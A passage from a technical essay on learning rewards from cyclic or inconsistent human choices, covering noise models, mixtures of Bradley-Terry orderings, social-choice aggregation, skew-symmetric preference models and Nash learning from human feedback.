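These benefits disappear if the learner's model assumes the wrong kind of error. Suppose a short-sighted person takes a small reward nearby because they never considered a larger one further away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will conclude that the distant reward isn't worth much more. In the simulations, this kind of mistake sometimes left the learner worse off than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. But in many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias and not its strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

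### Why behaviour alone can't identify the error

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour. They proved that a learner that sees only the behaviour can't recover both parts from a single set of data by favouring the simplest combination. This summary of the result follows Skalse and Abate (2024), *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*.

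The trouble comes from degenerate pairs, which are combinations of a reward and a planner that fit the behaviour perfectly but tell us nothing useful. Someone who goes round the cycle every time could be any of these people:

- A perfectly rational person whose only reward is for making exactly these choices: A when offered A or B, B when offered B or C, and C when offered C or A.
- A perfectly anti-rational person who always does whatever earns the least reward, and who would be rewarded for making the opposite choices.
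- A person who wants nothing and follows a fixed list of choices.

The proof that no utility function fits a cycle covers only functions that give each gamble a single number. The rational person in the list can still choose in a cycle, because their reward depends on what was on offer as well as on what they picked.

Choosing the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well, as scientists often do, fails here. Suppose we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies both the reward and the planner. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. A degenerate pair needs only that description and a few extra lines of code, such as "reward the person for doing this", so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. The explanation we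 want, that the person likes money and overlooks small differences in chance, also has to specify which part is the desire and which is the oversight, so it may well be longer.

Collecting more behaviour wouldn't solve the problem, because we could build all three degenerate pairs even from a record of what the person would do in every possible situation.

The program of Evans and colleagues avoids degenerate pairs because its designers considered only people who try to get what they value and fall short through false beliefs, noise or a specific form of impatience. This restriction is sensible, but it came from the researchers' knowledge of people, not from the trips on the map.

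### How far a slightly wrong model misleads

Any such restriction will be at least slightly wrong, so it matters how much small errors in the model of the person can distort the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

The discouraging result applies when actions can vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of observed actions, a person could behave almost exactly as the model assumes and still have a true reward very different from the one the learner infers. The proof constructs this person by changing their behaviour at exactly the actions the learner happened to observe. Hong and colleagues reasonably consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice.

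The encouraging result puts a limit on the average error:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × divergence

The divergence measures how far the person's real choice probabilities are from the assumed ones in the situations the person encounters. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of an action responds to changes in the reward. With c = 0.5, for example, a divergence of 0.01 keeps the expected squared error at or below 0.04. The result requires strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes that action more attractive. The condition fails in a simple navigation problem in the paper, even though it sounds natural.

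Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on ten people playing a game that involved landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the pad's position from these flawed flights. Its estimate became steadily more accurate as the researchers brought its assumed model of the players closer to their real behaviour.

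Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate are more pessimistic. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they work out which wrong assumptions are harmless even in the worst case. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can be wrong about β and still rank every course of action correctly. It will also find the best course of action for anyone who takes the best available action more often than any other, whatever pattern their mistakes follow. The gambler with the threshold doesn't meet this condition if what they want is money, since they usually take A over B although B pays more on average. A learner that assumes perfect rationality is not guaranteed the right answer if that assumption is even slightly wrong. None of the standard models guarantees the right answer if the learner is wrong about how the person discounts the future or about how actions lead to outcomes.

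In that paper they assumed that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct reward. In 2024 they proved that this is not guaranteed, however small the error. Suppose the learner assumes a discount rate of 0.90, so that a reward is worth 90% as much if it comes one step later. Any reward function can be changed by adding 900 points for entering a certain room and subtracting 1,000 points for leaving it one step later. At the moment of entry the penalty is worth 900 points and cancels the bonus, so a person with this discount rate would behave as before. But to someone with a rate of 0.91 the penalty is worth 910 points, so a visit to the room loses them 10 points. With a larger bonus and penalty, this loss could outweigh everything else they care about. The learner therefore treats the two reward functions as equivalent even though they would make this person behave very differently.

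Skalse and Abate also prove that slight changes in the observed behaviour can lead to a completely different reward. This happens on a small scale in the running example, where A won only one more comparison than C. If the person had chosen C over A once more, Bradley-Terry would have ranked C first.

The 2024 paper criticises Hong and colleagues for measuring errors by squared distance. A reward function with tiny values and its negative are close by this measure, but they rank everything in opposite orders. The paper also objects that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, and that they never establish when log-concavity should hold. These are fair criticisms of the bound as a guarantee, and Hong and colleagues list both the uniqueness and log-concavity assumptions among their limitations.

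Still, the two groups' results are compatible. Skalse and Abate mostly ask what a learner can guarantee when any reward function is possible. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, only one number was unknown, such as the position of the landing pad, which leaves little room for bonuses and penalties that cancel out. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions could avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true one is still included. So a slightly wrong model is probably good enough for finding out which of a few known things someone is aiming for, but much riskier for finding out what they value in general.

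A learner can also be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed a cheaper pack with more peanuts in it. A learner that assumes the shopper saw both packs will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In the worst cases in the paper's simulations, the learner inferred the opposite of the truth, but the typical mistake made no difference to what it did afterwards.

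### Deciding what counts as a mistake

People infer what others want every day, despite Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, because they share many assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong. A developer can give a learner similar assumptions by writing them down. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because they concern which behaviour counts as a mistake, and a learner can't determine that from behaviour alone. For the gambles, a developer might assume that people want the highest average winnings and that ignoring a six-point difference in chance is an oversight. Combined with the rule that the learner recovered, these assumptions give the order C, B, A.

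The developer's assumptions may be wrong, or may impose the developer's values on the user. But using Bradley-Terry also requires a normative assumption about what counts as a mistake, because it treats an option as better for the person if they choose it more often. Writing the assumption down at least lets other people challenge it.

The other way forward is to collect evidence besides choices, as Skalse and Abate recommend. A researcher could show the person all three gambles alongside their earlier choices and ask whether they would change any. If the person says they hadn't noticed how the chances added up, and switches to choosing B over A and C over B, this supports the order C, B, A. Response times could help too, since people tend to hesitate when they value two options about equally.

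Chan and colleagues simulated people partly because nobody can observe a real person's reward function directly. They point out that if researchers are wrong about what distorts people's choices or reports, they will stay wrong about what those people prefer. Asking someone to review their choices also requires an assumption, that they judge better when they can see all three gambles at once. That is easier to defend than an assumption about what went on in their head during sixty separate choices. The review also lets them say that they meant every choice, in which case the learner has little reason to treat the cycle as a mistake.

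## The view that cycles come from several orderings mixed together

Choices that come from more than one ordering can form a cycle even if none of them is a mistake. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet described how this happens in elections. According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026), the observation goes back to Ramon Llull's work on church elections in the thirteenth century.

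Suppose three annotators compare three responses to the same question. One wants a short answer and ranks them A, B, C. Another wants an accurate answer and ranks them B, C, A. The third wants a friendly answer and ranks them C, A, B. These are the three orders that Jim's adviser followed on different days, and they produce the same Condorcet paradox. Each annotator's ranking is transitive, but a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

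The learner then has to recover each ordering and its share of the mixture, whether the orderings belong to different people or to one person at different times.

### Six rankings behind the sixty choices

Three options can be ranked in six ways. The shares below reproduce the running example exactly.

| Ranking | Share | Adds to A over B | Adds to B over C | Adds to C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
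| A, B, C | 30% | 30 | 30 | |
| B, C, A | 20% | | 20 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 35% | 35 | | 35 |
| A, C, B | 5% | 5 | | |
| B, A, C | 5% | | 5 | |
| C, B, A | 5% | | | 5 |
| Total | 100% | 70 | 55 | 60 |

The shares could describe a hundred annotators or one person on a hundred occasions, and in either case nobody has made a mistake. The Bradley-Terry fit ranks the options A, C, B, an order that applies only 5% of the time.

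### Mixtures of Bradley-Terry models

A mixture of Bradley-Terry models has several sets of scores instead of one. For each choice, it picks a set of scores at random, with fixed probabilities called weights, and then applies the usual formula:

p(A over B) = sum of weight(k) × p(A over B under scores k), over every set of scores k

One common way to fit the model starts with a guess at the scores and weights. The learner calculates how likely each observed choice is to have come from each set of scores, then refits each set to the choices it probably produced. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

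Each set of scores allows for noise as well as an ordering, which affects how many orderings a learner needs. Two sets of Bradley-Terry scores can produce a majority cycle, but two error-free rankings can't, because the one with the larger share would win wherever they disagree. Suppose 22% of choices follow the order A, B, C without error. The other 78% follow C, B, A only weakly, with a 60% chance of picking B over A or C over B, and therefore a 69% chance of picking C over A. Overall, A beats B 53% of the time, B beats C 53%, and C beats A 54%.

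### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat the crowd and the changeable person as examples of the same problem, which they call hidden context: information that affects people's choices but that the reward model doesn't receive. It could be the annotator's identity, the day of the week, or the instructions the annotator was following. Their model gives each person a utility u(a, z) that depends on both the response a and the hidden context z, while the reward model must assign a the same score for every z.

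They prove that a Bradley-Terry fit still ranks responses by total wins in this setting, so it ignores how much each choice matters to the person making it. Their example is a chatbot that advises college applicants and could mention a grant for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and lose one point of utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain ten points. Mentioning the grant would gain users 1.2 points on average, but 80% of comparisons go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. If users had rated the responses on a shared scale of utility, ordinary regression would have recovered the average.

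Distributional preference learning gives each response a probability distribution over scores instead of a single score. In the mixture above, C comes first 40% of the time, last 35%, and in the middle 25%, while A comes in the middle most often. A single score rates A and C almost equally, but a distribution could show that C divides opinion more.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a dataset in which some annotators had to prefer helpful and honest responses, and others responses that refused harmful requests. The method detected this difference without labels showing which instructions applied. The researchers also tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to do things its developers trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks set helpfulness against harmlessness, so the two groups of annotators disagree about the response. When the researchers marked down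 responses with uncertain scores, the preference model favoured jailbroken responses much less often.

A distribution for each response still leaves out which preferences go together. A learner that knows 40% of people put C first can't infer from this what those people would prefer if C were unavailable. It needs the mixture, meaning the orderings and the share of people who hold each one.

### Why pairwise choices leave the mixture open

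The six shares in the table are not the only ones that fit. Some algebra shows that a mixture of rankings reproduces the running example whenever

- share of A, B, C = 25% + share of C, B, A
- share of B, C, A = 15% + share of A, C, B
- share of C, A, B = 30% + share of B, A, C

and the three shares on the right add up to 15%. If C, B, A accounts for the whole 15%, then C is the favourite 45% of the time and A 40%. If A, C, B accounts for it instead, A is the favourite 40% of the time and C only 30%. The two mixtures disagree about which option is the most common favourite, but they give identical choice probabilities for every pair, so collecting more comparisons would never tell them apart.

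The learner can still put upper limits on the share of people who like each option best. Anyone who likes A best will pick it over every other option, so their share can't exceed the lowest share A gets in any pair, which is 40%, against C. The same reasoning gives at most 30% for B and 45% for C. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds a method on these limits.

Asking about three options at once can remove the ambiguity. In the running example, asking which of the three is best is enough. The equations above imply that the share who answer A is 40% minus the share with the ranking B, A, C. If 35% answer A, then 5% have that ranking, and the shares who answer B and C determine the shares of the other rankings in the same way. Larger sets of options need fuller rankings, since ten options have only 45 pairs but over 3.6 million possible rankings. Raheja and Pochhi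 report a general result: when annotators differ, pairwise comparisons can't identify their hidden types, and rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

Recording who made each choice would also help, because someone who compares all three pairs consistently reveals a ranking. Without those records, the learner has to make an assumption about the mixture, usually that it contains only a few orderings. Fifty options form 1,225 pairs, while a mixture of five Bradley-Terry models has only about 250 unknowns, so recovering the mixture becomes plausible. The result still depends on the assumption.

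### What a single reward loses when preferences are pooled

Many developers use one reward model for everyone anyway. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, work out where such a model loses accuracy. A reward model first turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and then calculates a score from the embedding. The excess loss is how much worse the model predicts the pooled choices than a model that knew the true probability for every pair. It splits exactly into two parts:

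excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss comes from giving the same embedding to responses that people treat differently. The agreement cost is the remaining loss, which arises because no set of scores matches the pooled preferences between the embeddings.

Their example has three responses, each of which beats the next with probability 2/3 in a cycle. Two yes-or-no features describe the responses as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). An embedding that keeps only the first feature can't distinguish the first response from the third, so the model has to predict that the first beats the third with probability 1/2, when the true probability is 1/3. An embedding that keeps both features distinguishes all three responses, but differences of scores still can't reproduce the cycle. They add up to zero around any cycle, while the log-odds around this one add up to 3 ln 2, or about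 2.08. For the running example, the log-odds add up to about 1.45.

In this example, the richer embedding changes how the loss is labeled but not its total, because with either embedding the model's best prediction is 1/2 for every pair. More generally, a finer embedding can't raise the lowest loss a reward model can reach, because the model can always give equal scores to responses it could tell apart.

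Dong and colleagues ran experiments on synthetic data and on three real datasets: Jester (people's ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi), and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot conversations). As they increased the size of the embedding, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total of the two was often lowest at an intermediate size. By the argument above, this low point must reflect how the researchers fitted the scores or estimated the loss, because cycles alone can't produce it.

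The Jester and Sushi datasets are useful for studying the mixture view because one person's ratings or rankings can't form a cycle, so any cycle in the pooled comparisons must come from combining people. A positive agreement cost doesn't prove that there is a cycle, though, because it includes every departure from the Bradley-Terry formula. It can be positive even when the majority choices form a ranking, as they did for KitKat, M&M's and Fruit Snacks.

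### How likely a crowd is to produce a cycle

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that with at least three annotators, the probability of a majority cycle among the responses approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. They assume that each annotator strictly ranks all the responses and that each ranking comes from a Luce model. The model gives every response a positive weight and fills the ranking from the top, choosing each next response with probability proportional to its weight. If all the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely.

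When annotators have equal weight, cycles become common as the number of responses grows. Three annotators with random rankings of three responses produce a majority cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6%. Three hundred responses can be split into 100 separate groups of three, each with an independent 6% chance of a cycle. The probability that at least one of these groups contains a cycle is over 99%, even without counting overlapping groups.

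The number of responses grows in this theorem, although Dong and colleagues describe the result as being about a growing pool of annotators. Adding annotators has a much smaller effect. With three responses and equally likely rankings, the chance of a cycle rises from about 6% with three annotators to just under 9% with an unlimited number. If the responses have different weights in a Luce model, the chance of a cycle eventually falls towards zero as annotators are added. This is because pairwise choices under that model follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so the majority choices of a large enough crowd would match the ranking by weight.

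Under the theorem's own assumptions, a reward model could represent the whole population correctly, and the cycles belong to the particular annotators who took part. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a population's preferences are cyclic. The cycles are still an obstacle if the aim is to satisfy those annotators. The assumptions also leave out any preferences that annotators share, such as a dislike of rude answers, beyond what one weight per response can express.

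The same five researchers offer a counterpoint in a later 2025 paper with Jiancong Xiao as first author. As Dong and colleagues summarise it, if only one annotator labels each comparison, RLHF respects majority preferences and ranks first any response that beats all the others. When the data include every pair, with one label each, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their number of wins, so a response that beats all the others comes first. If there are no cycles, this ranking also agrees with every label. But with only one label per pair, the "majority" is one person's opinion, and another annotator might have answered differently. Cycles also remain unresolved, since three responses that beat one another in a circle have one win each and get equal scores.

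### Several orderings in language models

Chawla and colleagues apply the mixture view to language models' choices. They asked seven models with publicly available weights to compare 50 items in each of four tasks: which of two jokes is funnier, which person a self-driving car should sacrifice (the Moral Machine dilemmas), which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each model compared every pair many times, with four versions of the prompt, both orders of the items, and random letters as labels.

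They first tested whether a single ordering with noise could explain the answers. For every three items, ranked by total wins as i, j, k, they measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity:

shortfall = larger of p(i over j) and p(j over k), minus p(i over k), or zero if this is negative

The test statistic is the average shortfall over all groups of three. To estimate its size under a single ordering, they fitted a curve relating the difference in two items' total wins to the probability of choosing one over the other. The curve could have any shape as long as it never fell. They then simulated 1,000 sets of choices from it. The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones for nearly all combinations of model and task, and it remained so when they analysed each prompt and order separately. In one cycle, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice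 a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

The statistic doesn't detect every cycle. In the running example, the ranking by wins is A, C, B. A beats B more often than either A beats C or C beats B, so the shortfall is zero.

The researchers' conclusion that no single utility could explain the choices, however noisy, is too strong. They define a random utility model as one in which the noise on every item is independent and has the same distribution, which implies strong stochastic transitivity. Many economists use the term for any probability distribution over utilities, which would include the mixture behind the running example. Even a single ordering can fail the test if some items are noisier than others. Suppose a language model's population estimates are fairly precise for cities A and B but very noisy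 for C. It may choose A over B 92% of the time and A over C only 74% of the time, although its best estimate for C is far below those for A and B. The test also uses total wins to approximate the hidden scores, which works best when the scores are close together.

Next, they fitted mixtures of up to five Bradley-Terry models, with an added chance of a random answer. They summarised each result as an effective number of orderings, which is 2 when two orderings are equally common and about 1.4 when they are split 90% to 10%.

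| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

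The asterisks mark four fits that Chawla and colleagues flag for poor convergence, meaning the fitting procedure hadn't settled on a reliable answer. The highest counts may also be less reliable, because in tests on artificial data with known orderings, the method worked well for up to four orderings but less well for five, the most it could find.

The mixture generally predicted choices between unseen pairs as well as or better than a single Bradley-Terry model, with the largest gains on half-lives and the Moral Machine. This is reasonable evidence that one set of scores isn't enough. But the researchers didn't compare the mixture with a model of truly cyclic preferences, which might have predicted the choices equally well. Eight of the 28 fits produced only one ordering, even though the test had rejected a single ordering for the same models and tasks. OLMo's answers on half-lives had some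 of the largest violations, and the mixture didn't explain them.

The same analysis gave clearer results on human answers to the Moral Machine. One ordering, with a weight of 59%, favoured children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favoured law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives. A third, with the remaining 15%, had no obvious interpretation. A single averaged ordering would have hidden a moral disagreement that many people would recognise.

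However, an ordering in a mixture isn't always a set of values. In the task on city populations, DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in the most common one, but Denver's actual rank is 19th. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion.

### What would refute a mixture

A mixture of orderings can explain many patterns of choice, but not those that violate the triangle inequality. The same limit applies to a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, because any set of Bradley-Terry scores is equivalent to some mixture of rankings. If a person chose A over B, B over C and C over A 80% of the time each, the sum in the inequality would be 0.80 + 0.80 − 0.20 = 1.40. This exceeds the maximum of 1, so no mixture would fit. Regenwetter and colleagues have tested individual people's choices against the inequality.

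The running example satisfies the inequality, but we could still reject the mixture view if we knew which answers came from the same round. If the person keeps one ordering throughout each round and makes no mistakes, none of the twenty rounds should contain a cycle. If they switch orderings at random before every question, the chance that a round contains the cycle is 0.70 × 0.55 × 0.60, or 23%, so we should expect four or five such rounds in twenty. If eleven rounds contained the cycle, which is the most the totals allow, neither version of the mixture would be believable.

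The equivalent test for a crowd is to have each annotator compare all three pairs. If most annotators choose transitively and the cycle appears only in the totals, the mixture view is right about that crowd. If the same annotators repeat the cycle individually, differences between them can't explain it.

### Whose ordering to serve

A developer who has recovered the orderings still has to decide which one to follow. When the orderings all belong to one person, it is often enough to find out which one applies at the moment. On a Monday, Jim should offer his adviser the alumni centre, whatever she prefers on other days. If the learner can observe the context or ask about it, the cycle disappears.

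Many people may have to share one system. Rawat points out that a reward model trained on pooled labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors combines their views by a hidden rule, rather than following society's preferences. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* gives an example of ranking by total pairwise wins, where an option gets one win each time a person ranks it above another option. Two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Red has 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2, so red comes first even though three of the five people like blue best.

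Green affects the result although nobody likes it best. Without it, blue would beat red by three votes to two. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) similarly warns that adding near-copies of an option can change the winner. Siththaranjan and colleagues observe that the rule also rewards dishonesty. If the three who like blue best claimed to prefer green to red, blue would have 6 wins, green 5 and red 4.

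A system could instead provide each option as often as people rank it first, which voting theorists call random dictatorship. This would avoid some of these problems, but Kim and colleagues show that no method can do it exactly from pairwise choices, because those choices don't determine what share of people favour each option. Their method aims for approximate proportionality. In the running example, a system could provide A, B and C in proportion to the upper limits of 40, 30 and 45. Each group would then get its favourite at least 87% as often as it would under exact proportionality, whatever the true mixture.

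Rawat also lists proposals to train a separate model for each user and to maximise the satisfaction of the worst-off group. Nash policies, which choose responses that no alternative beats on average, don't require orderings. Proportional sharing suits matters of taste, such as jokes, where different users can get different answers, but it makes less sense for factual questions, such as the population of Denver, where the model should always give the right answer.

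## The view that the preference itself is cyclic

The noise and error views assume that a utility function underlies a person's choices, and the mixture view assumes one for each ordering in the mixture. But a person might review their choices, notice the cycle, and say that they meant each choice. If so, there is no hidden ranking to recover, and the learner should represent the cycle itself.

### Preferences about pairs

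A utility function gives each option a fixed value, but what matters about an option can change with the alternative. Someone who accepts a job may mind missing out on what the other job offered, so how they feel about the job they took depends on which one they turned down.

Economists represent such preferences with a function of two options, v(x, y). It is positive if the person prefers x to y, negative if they prefer y to x, and zero if they are indifferent. The function must be skew-symmetric, which means that swapping the options changes only the sign:

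v(x, y) = −v(y, x)

An ordinary utility function is the special case v(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). In that case v(A, C) = v(A, B) + v(B, C), so a person who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Without a utility function, this equation need not hold, and v(A, B), v(B, C) and v(C, A) can all be positive.

For a few options, v can be a table. For infinitely many, the economist Wayne Shafer proved in 1974 that a suitable function exists under mild conditions. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) lists these conditions as completeness (the person can compare any two options) and continuity (roughly, a strict preference still holds after a tiny change in the options).

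Peter Fishburn extended the idea to lotteries in the 1980s. To compare two lotteries, he averaged v over every pair of outcomes they could produce:

v(lottery p, lottery q) = sum of p(X) × q(Y) × v(X, Y), over all outcomes X and Y

This is called skew-symmetric bilinear utility, and it reduces to ordinary expected utility when v is a difference of utilities.

### Regret

Regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden introduced in 1982, gives a reason someone might have a cyclic preference. Suppose three tickets pay out on the roll of a die.

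| Ticket | Roll of 1 or 2 | Roll of 3 or 4 | Roll of 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| Y | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| Z | $30 | $10 | $20 |

A person who takes X instead of Y will miss out on $10 if the roll is 4 or lower. If they take Y, they will miss out on $20 if the roll is 5 or 6. Suppose that missing out on twice as much feels four times as bad, so that regret grows with the square of the amount. Then

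v(X, Y) = (−10² − 10² + 20²) / 3 = 67

The person prefers X to Y because they would rather risk two small regrets than one large one. The same calculation gives 67 for Y against Z and for Z against X, so their preferences form a cycle.

Each of the three tickets gives an equal chance of winning $10, $20 or $30. Someone who cared only about the money would be indifferent between them, and so would someone who would never find out the roll. The person with the cyclic preference cares about what they might have had, which isn't a miscalculation. No score for a single ticket can capture that concern.

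*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) lists other theories that each amount to a particular choice of v. In salience theory, for example, people give more weight to payoff differences that stand out. Whether many people have cyclic preferences is a separate and disputed question.

### Splitting the sixty choices into scores and a cycle

A person with a cyclic preference can also make mistakes. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues allow for this by adding noise to v, so that the person chooses x over y when v(x, y) plus the noise is above zero. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, v(x, y) equals the log-odds of choosing x over y, ln(p / (1 − p)). In the running example, v is 0.85 for A over B, 0.20 for B over C, and 0.41 for C over A.

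We can split the log-odds into a part explained by differences in the options' scores and a cyclic part. An option's score is its average log-odds against all three options, counting zero against itself. A's score is (0 + 0.85 − 0.41) / 3, or about 0.15. C's is 0.07 and B's is −0.22. For each pair, subtracting the difference in scores from the log-odds leaves the cyclic part.

| Choice | Log-odds | Difference in scores | Cyclic part |
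|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| B over C | 0.20 | −0.28 | 0.48 |
| C over A | 0.41 | −0.08 | 0.48 |

The rows add up apart from rounding. The scores are close to the Bradley-Terry scores of 0.13, 0.07 and −0.20, and they give the same order. But the cyclic part is larger than any difference between two scores. With only the cyclic part, the person would choose A over B 62% of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A.

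Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that only one such split gives a difference of scores plus a remainder that averages to zero for every option. But the averages depend on which options the learner includes, so adding a fourth option could change both parts.

### Vectors in place of scores

A table of v covers only the options that someone has already compared, but a language model can always produce new responses. One solution is to train a model that takes two responses together and predicts which one people prefer. Such a model can represent any cycle, but comparing every pair among 100 responses means running it on 4,950 pairs. Its prediction can also depend on which response comes first.

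Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a general preference model that reads each response only once. It gives each response a vector, a list of numbers, instead of a single score. It then compares two vectors with a fixed skew-symmetric matrix, a grid of numbers that guarantees v(x, y) = −v(y, x). When each vector has two numbers, (a, b), the formula is

v(x, y) = a(x) × b(y) − b(x) × a(y)

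If we draw the vectors as arrows from a central point, x beats y whenever the shorter turn from x to y is anticlockwise. Three arrows spaced evenly around a circle therefore form a cycle, like rock, paper and scissors.

The running example fits exactly with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.16, 0.85) and C at (−0.16, −0.41). For A and B, the formula gives 1 × 0.85 − 0 × (−0.16) = 0.85. The other two pairs give 0.41 for C over A and 0.20 for B over C.

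Bradley-Terry is the special case where every vector has the same second number. If that number is 1, a response with score r has the vector (r, 1), and the formula gives r(x) − r(y). All the vectors then end on one straight line above the centre, so they can't go all the way round it.

With longer vectors, the model adds up the results from several such circles, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it can reproduce any skew-symmetric table if the vectors are long enough. They report almost perfect accuracy on a dataset of cyclic preferences. A Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing there, as expected, because its best fit to a perfect cycle gives every option the same score. The result shows that the model can learn cycles that are in the data, but not how often people's preferences contain them.

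### Adding a scalar reward

Most people would want some responses to beat all the others, however complicated their tastes. For example, a correct answer should beat three wrong ones that differ only in style, even if preferences among those three are cyclic. Huang and colleagues study whether the general preference model can represent both such a cycle and an option that dominates it.

Vectors of two numbers can't represent both a cycle and an option that beats everything in it. The cycle's arrows must go all the way round the circle, but an option can beat them all only if they all lie within half a turn of it in the same direction. Vectors of four numbers are enough, because they give two circles, one for the cycle and one for the dominant option's advantage.

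They also claim in the theorem that for vectors of any fixed length, some cycle leaves no room for a dominant option, but the proof doesn't establish this. It builds a cycle by copying the same circle into every part of the vector, and shows that no new vector could beat all the cycle's members. It shows this only for those particular vectors, and a learner could choose different ones. The four-number construction from the first half of the theorem, scaled up, produces exactly the same preferences among the cycle's members and leaves room for a dominant option. Vectors of a fixed length do run out of room if the model must match enough complicated preferences exactly, but the cycle in the proof isn't an example.

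Huang and colleagues' own Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary reward to the cyclic part:

v(x, y) = r(x) − r(y) + cyclic part(x, y)

A dominant response can then win by having a high enough r. The two-number version is a special case of the general preference model with four numbers, so it can't represent anything new, but it may make rankings easier to learn.

They tested this on synthetic cycles built from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which AI systems rate responses on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. They picked three responses so that the first beat the second on one quality, the second beat the third on another, and the third beat the first on yet another. They added a fourth response that beat all three. The hybrid model learned the dominant response faster than a general preference model with four numbers and reached higher final accuracy. But the researchers created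 the cycles by changing the criterion from one comparison to the next, so nobody held these cyclic preferences.

The results on ordinary data are less impressive. RewardBench 2 tests whether a model can pick out the best of several responses. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a language model to compare GPT-4 Turbo's answers with those of a model trained with each preference model's feedback. The table shows the percentage correct on RewardBench 2 for the best version of each preference model, and the percentage of wins on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length. Gemma and Llama are the small language models underlying the preference models.

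| Preference model | RewardBench 2, Gemma | RewardBench 2, Llama | AlpacaEval 2.0, Gemma | AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.9 | 70.1 | 40.1 | 40.6 |
| General preference model | 56.4 | 70.1 | 40.3 | 41.1 |
| Hybrid | 57.6 | 71.0 | 43.0 | 40.6 |
| Hybrid with changing weights | | | 44.8 | 41.9 |

On RewardBench 2, the hybrid's lead over the best alternative is 1.2 points with Gemma and 0.9 with Llama. Differences this small could easily come from details of training. One version of the Llama model scored 0.6 points higher without a constraint that was supposed to help. Huang and colleagues also highlight the hybrid's performance on questions with several equally good answers. Every score in that category is a multiple of 1/102, which suggests that there were 102 questions and the hybrid won by one question.

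Better scores also aren't evidence of cycles, because a single reward could pick out the best response every time if it were accurate enough. The most successful version, which changes the weights during training, relies least on the cyclic part. It starts by ignoring the cyclic part and doubling the weight of the reward part. By the third and last round, the cyclic part still has only 42% of its normal weight, while the reward part has 158%.

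This part of the model may not be purely cyclic. It contains some ranking unless the vectors average to zero. In one of their models, Huang and colleagues found an average of about (0.13, −0.51), where every vector has length 1. They acknowledge that the cyclic part may have captured some of the ranking.

### Choosing without a utility function

A learner with a utility function picks the option with the highest utility. In a cycle there is no such option, because something else beats each of them. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a different goal. A policy is a rule for responding, which may pick responses at random with chosen probabilities. They look for a policy that no other policy beats on average:

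best policy = the π that maximises the lowest p(π over π′), over every rival policy π′

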